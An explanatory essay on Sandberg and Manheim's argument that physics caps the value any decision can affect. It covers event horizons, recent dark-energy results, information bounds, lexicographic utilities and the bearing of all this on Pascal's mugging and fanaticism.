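# Manheim and Sandberg on whether physics puts a finite upper limit on value

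## The question and the physics behind it

Infinite ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes or acts when the value at stake may be infinite. If the universe goes on forever and holds infinitely many happy people, curing one person of a disease adds a finite good to an infinite total, and the total stays the same. A theory that ranks acts by the total value in the world, as simple forms of utilitarianism do, would therefore rank the cure no higher than doing nothing, or even than a murder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the problem in "Infinite Ethics" (2011).

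Infinite values cause further problems when outcomes are uncertain. Decision theorists usually describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. They then compare gambles by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An infinite payoff in that sum outweighs all the finite ones, however unlikely it is. A one-in-a-trillion chance of infinite bliss has infinite expected value, which is more than any certain finite good and exactly as much as a fifty-fifty chance of the same bliss.

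Very large finite payoffs cause a milder version of the same problem. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a passer-by's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a benefit so enormous that handing it over has the higher expected value, even if the chance that the stranger is honest is only one in a quadrillion. Some philosophers accept conclusions of this sort. Their view, called fanaticism, is that any chance of a large enough payoff, however small the chance, is better than a certain modest good. These problems matter most to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now, or the main one, because the case for it depends on how much value the far future could hold.

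Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that no decision can change more than a finite amount of value, unless current physics is wrong in fairly specific ways. If they are right, practical ethics can set aside cases involving infinite value. Pascal's mugging is harder to set aside, because a finite limit can still be absurdly high.

### The paper and what it assumes

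The idea came up at a conference of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, and a presentation by the philosopher Will MacAskill prompted the paper. Anders Sandberg was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and David Manheim at 1DaySooner, a non-profit. According to the speaker notes for Foresight Institute's recorded talk *The Upper Limit to Value*, Sandberg's background is in computational neuroscience and mathematical modelling, and Manheim works on large-scale risks, chiefly in biosecurity and AI alignment. They thank the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, among others, for comments on the physics. Manheim announced the work as a public preprint in a forum post, *The Upper Limit of Value*. It seems to have remained a preprint, since the PhilArchive copy is still dated 27 January 2021 and no journal version has turned up.

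Sandberg and Manheim assume a single universe that obeys physics as currently (and partially) understood, so nothing travels faster than light and everything is subject to the laws of thermodynamics. They assume that brains, human or otherwise, also obey physical law, and that value is either an objective function of the physical world or something subjective that physical brains can conceive. They also assume that value matters only through choices, so the word has no meaning outside a comparison or decision.

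Manheim and Sandberg's argument depends heavily on the assumption that value is tied to choice. On this assumption, only the accessible universe counts, meaning the part we could ever reach or affect, so they can concede that the universe as a whole may be infinite. Bostrom's puzzle arises for people who want to add up value everywhere, including places that no act can affect, and those people will not accept the assumption.

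Infinities can also come from sources other than an infinite universe. Someone may have a lexicographic preference, in which any amount of one good outweighs every amount of another. They might, for example, refuse to trade a life for any number of bananas. Someone may assign an outcome an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, and still pursue it, which makes sense only if the outcome has infinite value. Or someone may believe in acausal influence, the supposed relevance of one's choice to what similar agents do elsewhere, with no causal link between them. Manheim and Sandberg reply to all three, but their replies on lexicographic preferences and infinitesimals assume a finite stock of matter and physical states, so the physics, which they put in an appendix, comes first here.

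### A horizon around everything we could reach

The observable universe has a radius of about 46.5 billion light-years. Much less of it is reachable. Space is expanding, the expansion is speeding up, and most of the galaxies now visible are receding too fast for anything that leaves Earth today to catch them. The cosmological event horizon is the distance beyond which nothing sent from here now, even at light speed, will ever arrive. The formula for it is

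$$\chi = c\int_{t_{\text{now}}}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{a(t)}$$

where $a(t)$ is the scale factor, the amount by which distances between galaxies have stretched relative to today. In a short time $dt$ a light signal covers a distance $c\,dt$. Dividing by $a(t)$ converts that into distance on a map of the universe as it is now, where later stretches of the journey count for less. The integral adds up the whole future journey. If the sum is finite, there is a farthest place the signal can get to.

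Whether the integral of $1/a$ is finite depends on how fast the scale factor $a(t)$ grows, which depends on $w$, the ratio of pressure to energy density in whatever dominates the universe. Ordinary matter has $w = 0$, radiation has $w = 1/3$, and a cosmological constant (Einstein's $\Lambda$, the simplest form of dark energy) has $w = -1$. For a constant $w$ above $-1$, the scale factor grows as $t^{2/(3(1+w))}$. The integral converges only when that exponent is greater than 1, which requires $w < -1/3$. This is also the condition for the expansion to speed up rather than slow down. In a universe of matter alone, the exponent is 2/3, and the distance a signal covers on today's map grows as $t^{1/3}$, slowly but without limit. With a cosmological constant, the scale factor grows exponentially and the integral converges.

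Sandberg and Manheim put the horizon at 14.5 billion light-years, which looks a little low. With round modern values (matter at 30 per cent of the universe's energy, a present expansion rate of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec), the integral comes to about 16 billion, but the difference does not affect the argument. The matter anyone could ever collect is at most $(4\pi/3)\chi^3\rho_0$, the volume inside the horizon times today's matter density. Measured in today's distances, the horizon also shrinks over time, so galaxies that are reachable now will not be reachable later.

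Faster-than-light travel would break this limit. It would also make time travel possible, which Sandberg and Manheim think would create worse problems for value theory than a finite limit would.

### Heat death and Dyson's way round it

A finite region could still produce infinite value if it lasted forever. Manheim and Sandberg argue that heat death, the end state in which no usable energy remains, rules this out. On current theories, protons eventually decay, which removes all ordinary matter, the only kind known to support life or computation. Black holes evaporate later. Only isolated particles then remain, too far apart in expanding space to affect one another. Random fluctuations would continue and might occasionally produce a thinking brain, but no present action could influence them.

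In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to outlast this. Processing information takes less energy in colder surroundings. A civilisation with a fixed store of energy could therefore think in bursts, hibernate for longer and longer periods between them, and wake each time to a colder universe. The energy needed for each step of thought would fall towards zero, and a finite store would be enough for an unlimited number of steps.

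Accelerating expansion defeats the scheme, as Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000. It creates an event horizon that gives off faint radiation at a fixed temperature, much as a black hole does, so the universe can't cool below that temperature. Any long-running computation has to correct its errors, and each correction uses energy. The minimum energy needed depends on the temperature, so it can't fall below a fixed amount either, and a finite supply of energy runs out after finitely many corrections.

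The horizon therefore does two jobs in the argument: it caps the matter within reach, and it rules out Dyson's scheme.

### Is dark energy weakening?

Sandberg and Manheim relied on a measurement of $w = -0.98 \pm 0.06$, far from $-1/3$. They wrote that there was neither evidence nor counter-evidence for a $w$ that changes over time, and that observation might not settle the matter for the foreseeable future, but this part of the paper is now dated.

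The change came mostly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies and uses a regular pattern in their spacing to measure the expansion. Cosmologists combine its maps with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, and with supernovae of known brightness. They then fit $w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a)$, where $w_0$ is today's value and $w_a$ describes the drift. According to *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, a review of the evidence on both sides by Lahav and Shah (2026), the combined data departed from a cosmological constant by 4.2 sigma in 2025. Better calibration of the supernovae has since reduced that to 3.2–3.4 sigma, below the usual discovery threshold of 5 sigma.

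Other work in 2026 reached similar results. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, added measurements from hydrogen clouds in the distant universe and got 2.7 sigma without supernovae and 3.2 with them. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), which analyses all six years of the separate Dark Energy Survey, gives 2.3 to 3.2 sigma, depending on which kind of data is left out. Underestimated error bars don't seem to explain the result, since loosening them in *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) only moved it from 3.15 to 3.07 sigma. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported on a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae that supports the same conclusion.

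This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the analyses share much of their data. Lahav and Shah convert 3.2 sigma into odds of roughly 5 to 1 in favor of changing dark energy, and they conclude that the case is "Not Proven", a term they take from an old Scottish court verdict.

Changing dark energy could remove the horizon. The integral runs to infinity, so the answer depends on $w$ in the far future. Even the fits with changing dark energy put $w_0$ at around $-0.7$ to $-0.85$, which means the expansion is still accelerating today. But with the illustrative values that Lahav and Shah use, $w_0 = -0.75$ and $w_a = -0.85$, dark energy's $w$ rises past $-1/3$ once distances have grown by about 50%, and it keeps rising. In about 6 billion years matter dominates again and the expansion slows for good, and a universe that expands forever while slowing down has no event horizon.

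But that formula summarises the past. Nobody has data from the future, and models that fit the existing data about equally well part company there:

- *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) describes a dark energy field whose acceleration is temporary, and notes that the event-horizon integral then diverges.
- Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?*, test a model in which the expansion slows towards a standstill without ever reversing.
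- Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find in one model a 93.8 per cent preference for a future with negative vacuum energy, which may end in collapse.

A collapse would also be consistent with Manheim and Sandberg's argument, since time would end. They mention one exotic exception, Frank Tipler's "Omega Point", a collapsing universe with unbounded energy for computation. Dark energy's equation of state could also change for a while and then settle below $-1/3$, in which case the horizon would remain.

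The horizon was a nearly settled fact, and the new results make it conditional without refuting it. If there is no horizon, there is also no cap on matter and no temperature floor of the kind that defeated Dyson's proposal. Sandberg and Manheim argue that even then, the territory settled by any given date would be finite, and that indefinite survival would also require the predictions of proton decay and every other late-era disruption to be wrong. They thought it improbable that so many independent predictions would all fail. It still is, though the absence of a horizon is less far-fetched than it was in 2021, and nobody has yet observed a proton decaying. The DESI collaboration expects the first dark-energy results from its full five-year survey in 2027, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*. Lahav and Shah doubt that DESI and microwave background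 data will reach 5 sigma without many more supernovae.

### How much a finite region can hold

Infinities could still arise in finite space and time if a finite amount of matter could store unlimited information. Ordinary engineering suggests that it can't. Magnetic storage takes about a million atoms per bit, and a diamond built from two isotopes of carbon could in principle store one bit per atom. Manheim and Sandberg calculate that all the ordinary matter in the Milky Way, turned into such carbon, would hold $9.3\times10^{66}$ bits. Converting the galaxy's whole mass into light circulating in delay lines would raise the figure to $1.3\times10^{105}$.

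Cleverer media do not help indefinitely, because there are entropy bounds, physical limits on how much information a region of given size or energy can hold. The best known is Jacob Bekenstein's, from 1981. For a sphere of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$,

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c}$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. The intuition is that packing more information into a region takes finer variation in the fields there, finer variation takes energy, and energy gravitates. Past a certain point the region collapses into a black hole. For the Milky Way the bound comes to $2.5\times10^{106}$ bits, and for the reachable universe to $8.3\times10^{121}$.

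The covariant entropy bound ignores energy and uses only the area $A$ of the region's boundary:

$$I \le \frac{c^3 A}{4G\hbar}$$

with $G$ the gravitational constant. For one cubic centimetre this gives about $10^{66}$ bits, and here the main text slips. It multiplies that figure by the galaxy's volume, some $10^{68}$ cubic centimetres, and arrives at $10^{134}$ bits. But the bound grows with area, not volume. Nobody could fill every cubic centimetre of a galaxy to its individual limit, since the whole would collapse long before. Applied to a sphere 100,000 light-years across, the covariant bound gives roughly $10^{111}$ bits, and the Bekenstein figure in the paper's own appendix is lower again. The slip is enormous and, for the question of finitude, harmless.

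Theorists have described exotic states that would pack infinite information into a finite volume, but these seem to turn into black holes before anyone can read the information. Sandberg and Manheim also doubt infinite storage on thermodynamic grounds, because a device with unlimited memory could sort fast molecules from slow ones forever without using the energy needed to erase its records, which would make it a perpetual-motion machine.

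Physics also limits computing speed. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, a system with mean energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to move between two fully distinguishable states. That allows about $6\times10^{33}$ steps per second for each joule, or around $10^{93}$ steps per second for the entire mass of the galaxy. The bound limits only the rate; a limit on the total number of steps also depends on energy and time running out, so any doubts about heat death apply to it too.

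A limit in bits allows numbers much larger than the limit itself, because $N$ bits have $2^N$ possible states. Three bits, for example, have eight. The Milky Way's $2.5\times10^{106}$ bits therefore allow $2^{2.5\times10^{106}}$ states, a number with about $7.5\times10^{105}$ digits. The main text's $10^{134}$ bits would allow a number with $3\times10^{133}$ digits, so an error of 28 orders of magnitude in storage makes the number of states wrong by a factor too long to write out.

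A few symbols on paper can name a number far larger than any of these. But $N$ bits can distinguish only $2^N$ values, and Sandberg and Manheim point out that a code that includes numbers above that range cannot represent every smaller whole number exactly. This is a loss if value is a matter of comparison, because nobody can use the code to rank two outcomes that share a representation.

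## The argument from finite physics to finite value

Manheim and Sandberg treat value as a ranking based on choice. When someone picks one state of the world over another, or gives up one thing to get another, what they choose has the higher value for them. Enough of these choices would rank all possible states from worst to best. Nobody has to make all these choices, because the argument covers any choice that someone could make.

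A finite region has only finitely many possible states, so any preference order over them has finitely many ranks. If the region can hold $N$ bits, the best state is at most $2^N - 1$ steps above the worst. Inventing new goods doesn't extend the order forever, because time is limited and matter can be arranged in only finitely many ways. The order can also leave some goods uncompared. Someone who can't compare bananas with blueberries will still prefer two blueberries to one, so their preferences form separate chains, each finite.

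A ranking of states shows which are better, but not by how much. The third-best state might be slightly better than the fourth, or vastly better. A utility function adds this information by giving each state a number, and if there are finitely many states and each gets an ordinary number, one of those numbers must be the largest. People who rank one state infinitely above another can object that no ordinary number seems to fit. Uncertainty about outcomes creates another, harder difficulty.

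Sandberg explained the idea in terms of brains in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. His own brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and stores a finite amount of information, so there is a largest value that it can represent. If two works of art both reached that maximum, he could not rank them. Sandberg agreed with the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that valuing is a process that requires information. He also called the result "kind of trivial", and expected readers who wanted a metaphysical limit on value to feel cheated. He said that values too big for any brain to represent might exist, but that brains could not choose between them.

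Someone can accept all of the physics and still deny that value is finite if they think one world can be better than another even when no possible mind could tell the two apart. Sandberg and Manheim answer that such a difference could never affect a decision.

### "Infinitely better" in finite numbers

Sandberg and Manheim show that in a finite universe, a utility function that uses ordinary numbers can express a lexicographic preference, such as the refusal to trade a life for any number of bananas. Philosophers and economists usually hold that such a function cannot express these preferences.

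Suppose there are three goods, and any amount of A outweighs every amount of B, while any amount of B outweighs every amount of C. Let $M$ be the largest quantity of any one good that could exist, and let $N_A$, $N_B$ and $N_C$ be the quantities that do exist. The paper gives this utility function:

$$U = N_C + (M+1)\,N_B + (M^2+1)\,N_A$$

As printed, it doesn't work. With $M = 10$ the weights are 1, 11 and 101. Ten units of B score 110 and one unit of A scores 101, so B comes out ahead. The failure appears only when the world holds almost as much B as it could, but the preference was supposed to hold for every amount. Changing the last weight repairs it:

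$$U = N_C + (M+1)\,N_B + (M+1)^2\,N_A$$

The weights are now 1, 11 and 121. Ten units of B and ten of C score 120, while a single unit of A scores 121. The quantities behave like the digits of a number written in base $M+1$, so one A outweighs all the lower goods combined for the same reason that 100 is more than 99. With $n$ goods the highest possible score is $(M+1)^n - 1$, which is finite, so the slip doesn't affect the conclusion.

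Sandberg and Manheim use the correct rule themselves in a footnote. They calculate that the mass of the Milky Way would make about $2\times10^{43}$ bananas or $3\times10^{45}$ blueberries. (They assume a blueberry weighs half a gram, so the second figure should be twice as large.) When outcomes are certain, someone who would not trade a life for any number of bananas, or a banana for any number of blueberries, chooses exactly like someone who values a life at about $6\times10^{88}$ blueberries, which is less than a googol ($10^{100}$).

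Commenters on Manheim's forum post objected to the role of $M$. One pointed out that the weights have to change whenever we learn that we can affect more of the universe than we thought, although people don't normally want to change their utility function just because they learned a fact. This commenter had a version that works for unlimited quantities, but its total score is no longer the sum of a separate score for each good. Another noted that someone who doesn't know the upper limit can't safely choose the weights, because enough bananas might outscore a life.

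Manheim agreed that the construction was ad hoc. It is one of infinitely many that would represent the same preferences, since the gap between two goods can be arbitrarily wide but finite. Manheim also accepted that anyone who means a lexicographic preference literally has a reason to find out what the bound is.

That reply works if some value of $M$ is certain to be large enough. On the standard cosmology, one could choose a value far larger than needed and never have to revise it. If dark energy fades and the event horizon disappears, there may be no such value.

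### What uncertainty adds

So far every outcome has been certain. Sandberg and Manheim follow the philosopher Frank Ramsey in holding that the sizes of utilities get their meaning from choices under uncertainty. If someone prefers a 1 per cent chance of A to the certainty of B, A must have more than 100 times the utility of B, measured from a baseline of getting neither. The smaller the chance of A they would accept over a certain B, the larger A's utility must be relative to B's.

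This breaks the construction with the bananas. Let $W$ be the value of a life, measured in bananas. One treatment saves a patient with probability $p + \delta$. Another saves the patient with probability $p$ and comes with a free banana. Someone who puts lives strictly first will choose the treatment with the better odds, however small $\delta$ is. For expected value to agree, the extra chance of a life has to outweigh the banana:

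$$\delta W > 1$$

If $\delta$ is $10^{-50}$, then $W$ has to be more than $10^{50}$, so the figure of about $2\times10^{43}$ that was enough for outcomes that are certain is too small. If $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, no finite $W$ is large enough. Sandberg and Manheim therefore need a limit on how finely probabilities can vary. They try to base it on a smallest probability that can mean anything to a decision-maker, and admit that the idea is "conceptually fraught".

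### Robert and the smallest meaningful probability

Manheim and Sandberg imagine a man called Robert, who can have either one dollar for certain or a $10^{-100}$ chance of $100 billion. If he takes the gamble, he must value the $100 billion about $10^{100}$ times as much as the dollar.

What would convince Robert that he had won? A bank statement might be a forgery or a mistake, and checking the balance twice adds almost nothing, because the same error would show up both times. He could ask everyone he knows and read about it in the newspapers. Suppose that all this evidence together is $10^{50}$ times likelier if the money is real than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by that ratio:

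$$10^{-100} \times 10^{50} = 10^{-50}$$

Robert would still be almost certain he hadn't won. He can work this out in advance, so by taking the gamble he gives up a dollar for something he could never believe he had received. Manheim and Sandberg find this absurd. They add that if less evidence would convince him, then his probability was never $10^{-100}$.

Manheim and Sandberg generalise from Robert to the rule that a probability has no meaning for decisions if no possible evidence could overcome it. Evidence is physical, so its strength is also limited. They generously set that limit at odds of $\exp(10^{123})$ to 1. This number is roughly the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe and has about $4.3\times10^{122}$ digits. The smallest meaningful probability is then one in $\exp(10^{123})$, which a finite utility can offset.

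Robert is a poor illustration of the rule. If someone writes down a sequence of 333 heads and tails and then tosses a coin 333 times, the chance of a match is $2^{-333}$, or about $6\times10^{-101}$, which is slightly lower than Robert's chance of winning. But anyone who saw the tosses match would believe that the sequence had come up, though they might well decide that the coin was rigged. Even if nobody writes down a prediction, whatever sequence comes up was just as improbable beforehand, and nobody has trouble believing it. Each toss is a new piece of evidence, while Robert's bank statements and newspapers could all stem from a single error. His difficulty comes from the figure of $10^{50}$ that Manheim and Sandberg chose for his evidence. Their general limit allows probabilities far smaller than $10^{-100}$.

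The rule also assumes that an outcome matters only if somebody could later be convinced it had happened. A sudden end to all life would leave nobody to convince, but people still have reason to care about it now.

In "Pascal's Muggle" (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", had treated probabilities like Robert's as a problem. In his example, a stranger offers to save a googolplex ($10^{10^{100}}$) of lives for five dollars, and the listener puts the chance that the offer is real at one in a googolplex. The stranger tears open the sky to prove his powers, but the listener still refuses, because no human experience could be a googolplex times likelier if the offer were real than if it were not. Later a colleague brings the listener a simple theory of dark energy that fits all the telescope data. The listener has to reject that too, because it implies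 that our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

Yudkowsky concluded that people who meet strong evidence for something they had thought that improbable should question their original estimate. Sandberg and Manheim say much the same about Robert after the event. Before the event, unlike Yudkowsky, they would exclude such an outcome from the decision altogether, which is safe only if the estimate was right.

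Their rule does avoid the trouble with the colleague's theory, since it doesn't require anyone to give a theory a low probability just because a lot would be at stake if it were true. A physicist could therefore accept the new theory on ordinary evidence, and would then have to recalculate the limit on value.

A floor under single probabilities also doesn't stop $\delta$, the difference between the two treatments' chances of saving the patient, from shrinking. Neither chance has to be small, since one could be 50 per cent and the other very slightly higher.

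Another of Manheim and Sandberg's arguments fills the gap better than the one involving Robert. Working out a probability takes memory and computation, and both are finite. Even a computer made from the whole reachable universe could represent only finitely many probabilities, so there would be a smallest difference between any two of them, and some finite $W$ is large enough.

Manheim and Sandberg are less convincing when they say that nobody can conceive of an infinitesimal probability. They argue that having a word or a formalism for it is not enough, just as drawing an 8 on its side doesn't show that someone understands infinity. But nobody has an intuition for $10^{-100}$ either, and they accept that people can reason about that with formal methods, which mathematicians also have for infinitesimals. This objection doesn't affect their argument from finite memory, which is that people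 can rank only finitely many options, however they reason, and that ordinary numbers can reproduce any such ranking.

### The mugger's finite offer

Sandberg and Manheim don't apply any of this to Pascal's mugging, so what follows goes beyond their text.

A finite limit on value rules out a mugger's promise of infinite bliss, as well as promises of finite amounts larger than physics allows. All the matter within reach, at 70 kilograms a person, would make a few times $10^{50}$ people. Even over many generations, the total would stay far below a googolplex.

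The limit also deals with the St Petersburg gamble, a classic puzzle about expected value. The gamble offers a 1/2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on forever. Each prize adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If nobody can save more than $10^{50}$ lives, the prizes stop growing after 166 doublings, and the gamble is worth about 167 lives.

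But suppose the mugger offers $10^{50}$ lives, and the chance that the offer is honest is $10^{-30}$. The number of lives is physically possible. The probability is about the same as correctly predicting 100 coin tosses in a row, so it is far above the smallest meaningful probability. The expected gain is $10^{20}$ lives, more than ten billion times the number of people now alive, so the finiteness of physics is no reason to keep the wallet.

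A finite limit on value stops the mugger in Pascal's mugging from raising the offer indefinitely. If the most that anyone can offer is $10^{50}$ lives, a person who thinks the mugger has a $10^{-60}$ chance of being honest can turn down every offer. How much this helps depends on what the limit is based on. If value could be as large as the number of possible physical states, refusing every offer would require more confidence that the mugger is lying than anyone has.

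### The price of refusing

Refusing the mugger requires a further assumption about probabilities or values. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability that someone can decide the fate of $N$ people should fall in proportion to $N$, since very few people can be in that position. The mugger then gains nothing by offering more. But Yudkowsky's stubborn character reasoned this way, and as a result he couldn't learn from the hole in the sky.

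Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" reply that keeps classical decision theory. They model it on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which is that other gods might reward the opposite behaviour. Yudkowsky had already doubted that remote possibilities for and against paying would cancel exactly, and with stakes this large, a small imbalance is enough to decide whether to pay.

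The other main options are a utility function with a low upper bound and a policy of discounting small probabilities. Both have drawbacks, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) work out in detail in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They begin with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile. After 50,000 of them, the person holds a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years with less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and dies that night.

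Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory accepts fanaticism, which means giving up a certain good, however great, for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one. A timid theory permits turning down an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

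Physical limits make the devil's offer much less troubling. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg put proton decay at somewhere beyond $10^{36}$ years. If happy life has to end at about that point, the devil can offer only 36 swaps, after which the ticket still works 96 per cent of the time. Spreading the same gain over 50,000 swaps would add less than 0.2 per cent to the payoff each time, and turning that down would not be very timid. The mugger, however, starts with a tiny probability and doesn't need a long series of swaps.

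A low bound on utility would stop the mugger. If the value of saving lives levelled off at around ten billion, then $10^{50}$ lives would be worth hardly more than ten billion, and a $10^{-30}$ chance of saving them would be worth next to nothing. But this is a timid view, and Beckstead and Thomas show where it leads:

- Suppose a coin toss decides between a very long happy life and a short spell of misery. One option gives $10^{10}$ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives $10^{80}$ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If $10^{10}$ years is already close to the bound, the first option is better, because the extra second outweighs all the extra years.
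- If great things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world may already be close to the bound, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would then achieve almost nothing.
- In a utopia with a happy recorded history, it could be better to help a few people only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true than to help everyone if it is false. Only in the terrible case is the world far enough from the bound for help to count.

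Manheim and Sandberg could avoid the problem with distant galaxies, since they count only the difference a decision makes. Beckstead and Thomas note that other philosophers have objected to that approach too.

Discounting small probabilities has different problems. The simplest rule is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. This fails when someone will receive a random length of happy life between zero and one year, because each exact length has a probability of zero, so the rule ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Even then, a chance of creating $10^{80}$ lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it. The repaired rule can also still favor very unlikely outcomes. With a threshold of 0.00001, a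 0.000011 chance of a big enough prize beats any certain good.

Paying the mugger avoids these problems. But people who pay because they think value rises in proportion to the number of lives, without limit, are reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness, together with a few weak assumptions, implies what they call infinity obsession, the view that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any certain finite payoff. Someone who reasons this way can't dismiss infinite payoffs just because value is probably finite.

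## The case that infinite value still matters

### Counting only what we can change

Bostrom and his critics agree that one person can affect only a finite amount of good or bad. Bostrom argues in "Infinite Ethics" that a finite change makes no difference to an infinite total, so every act comes out equally good.

Sandberg and Manheim answer that a decision should be judged by the difference it makes, not by the total value of the universe, and ordinary arithmetic can compare finite differences. A doctor who cures a patient adds one recovery to the world, whatever happens beyond the horizon. They think even people who want to add up everyone's welfare can use this answer, because everything outside the region a decision influences is the same either way and drops out of the comparison.

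Bostrom considered ranking acts by the good they cause instead of by how good the whole world is afterwards. This ends the paralysis for anyone who is certain that their acts have only finite effects, but he objected that nobody can be certain of that. Once someone gives any nonzero probability to causing something infinite, that possibility determines the result of the calculation, and finite goods no longer affect it. Most of the later disagreement is about such possibilities.

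### The chance that physics is wrong

A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim's forum post, gave a probability of more than 0.1 per cent to physics being wrong about finitude, and thought that far too high to dismiss in the way people dismiss Pascal's mugger. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of infinite value has infinite expected value, and that probability is far above the smallest that Manheim and Sandberg consider meaningful.

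Sandberg and Manheim admit that they can't refute the objection that current physics may be wrong. They connect it to the pessimistic meta-induction, an argument from the philosophy of science that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false because many past ones did. They reply that new theories usually build on old ones, as when Einstein explained gravity further, and that the new theories have tended to allow less. Relativity set a speed limit that Newton's mechanics lacked, and quantum mechanics limits what anyone can know or control at small scales. Even if most of the limits they cite turn out to be wrong in detail, other limits could take their place.

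This is a reason to lower the probability of infinite value, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero. The trend also has exceptions, since recent evidence on dark energy might loosen a limit.

Manheim replied on the forum that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways for value to be infinite. Anyone hoping for infinite value would have to stake everything on those errors and neglect the enormous finite value that almost certainly exists, which he found difficult to accept. But this choice follows from expected value theory once infinite payoffs are allowed, so his objection is to the theory itself.

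The paper questions expected value theory. People often take the theory to require risk neutrality, which means treating a 1 per cent chance of 100 lives as exactly as good as one life for certain. Sandberg and Manheim point out that two common arguments for risk neutrality fail here, because nobody can repeat or hedge a bet on which laws of physics hold. The first argument relies on repetition. Someone might prefer a certain $100 to a 60 per cent chance of $200, but if the same choice comes up 100 times, always gambling leaves them worse off only about 2 per cent of the time. The second relies on markets, where a risk-neutral trader can make a sure profit by taking on a risk and hedging it.

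Some arguments for maximising expected utility don't depend on repetition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms about single choices. But their axioms allow utility to level off as value grows, and one of them, continuity, rules out infinite utilities, so they don't help the critic much. Someone who gives up risk neutrality still has to choose a replacement, and as Beckstead and Thomas showed, every replacement has unattractive consequences.

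Sandberg and Manheim also appeal to the moral parliament, an idea that Bostrom developed with the philosopher Toby Ord for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. They use a later version by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, which draws on bargaining theory. Each theory gets delegates, who bargain over what to do, so a theory on which infinite value is at stake can't simply outvote the rest. This works for uncertainty about ethics, but the chance that physics is wrong is uncertainty about the world, which each delegate faces separately. A delegate for risk-neutral utilitarianism would still care only about the infinite possibilities, and would devote that theory's whole share to them.

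Sandberg and Manheim concede in their conclusion that any probability that they are wrong "would lead to an expected infinite value" and would make comparisons between finite values pointless, much as in Pascal's wager. Their replies show that value is finite if current physics is right, and offer some reasons not to let a small chance of infinite value decide everything, but they don't show that expected value is finite. This will be enough for readers who already reject fanaticism, but it gives committed maximisers of expected value no reason to change their minds.

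### Copies, baby universes and simulations

The researcher Carl Shulman denied that infinite effects were improbable. One of his arguments in the comments on *The Upper Limit of Value* starts from Newcomb's problem. A predictor with an excellent record puts $1,000 in a clear box, and puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will take just the closed box. The player then chooses between taking both boxes and taking only the closed one. Some people take both, reasoning that the million is already there or not, so they gain an extra $1,000 either way. "One-boxers" take only the closed box, because players who do that nearly always end up rich. They treat their choice as evidence that the million is there, although it can't cause the million to be there.

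Suppose space is infinite, as many cosmologists think. Manheim and Sandberg themselves assume that a region of a given size can be in only finitely many states, so the same arrangements of matter will recur infinitely often. There would be infinitely many people exactly like the reader, each facing the same choice and deciding the same way. A one-boxer who donates to charity can then expect infinitely many copies to donate as well. Shulman said he would multiply even the difference between eating a sandwich and not eating it by infinity, and that this follows from current cosmology plus one-boxing.

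Manheim first replied that a universe with bounded mass, space and time can't contain infinitely many copies of anything. Shulman explained that he meant the regions too distant for us to reach. Manheim answered that those regions don't matter to decisions because we can't influence them. That answer relies on the premise that only causal influence counts, which one-boxers in Newcomb's problem deny.

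Sandberg and Manheim instead reply that the usual case for non-causal decision theories is that people who follow them get better results, so it is "a bit perverse" to use these theories against the consequentialism that supports them. But Shulman is applying consequentialism to more consequences, not rejecting it. Sandberg and Manheim's stronger reply is that the universe could be very large but still finite, and so contain finitely many copies, though nobody knows whether it is finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, add that a small credence in non-causal decision theory may be enough to cause the problem, if people treat uncertainty about decision theory like uncertainty about facts.

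Manheim also suggested renormalising value, which means rescaling an infinite total to make it finite. The simplest way is to take an average. If infinitely many copies of a person each save one life, the total gain is infinite, but the average gain is one life per copy, and ordinary arithmetic works again.

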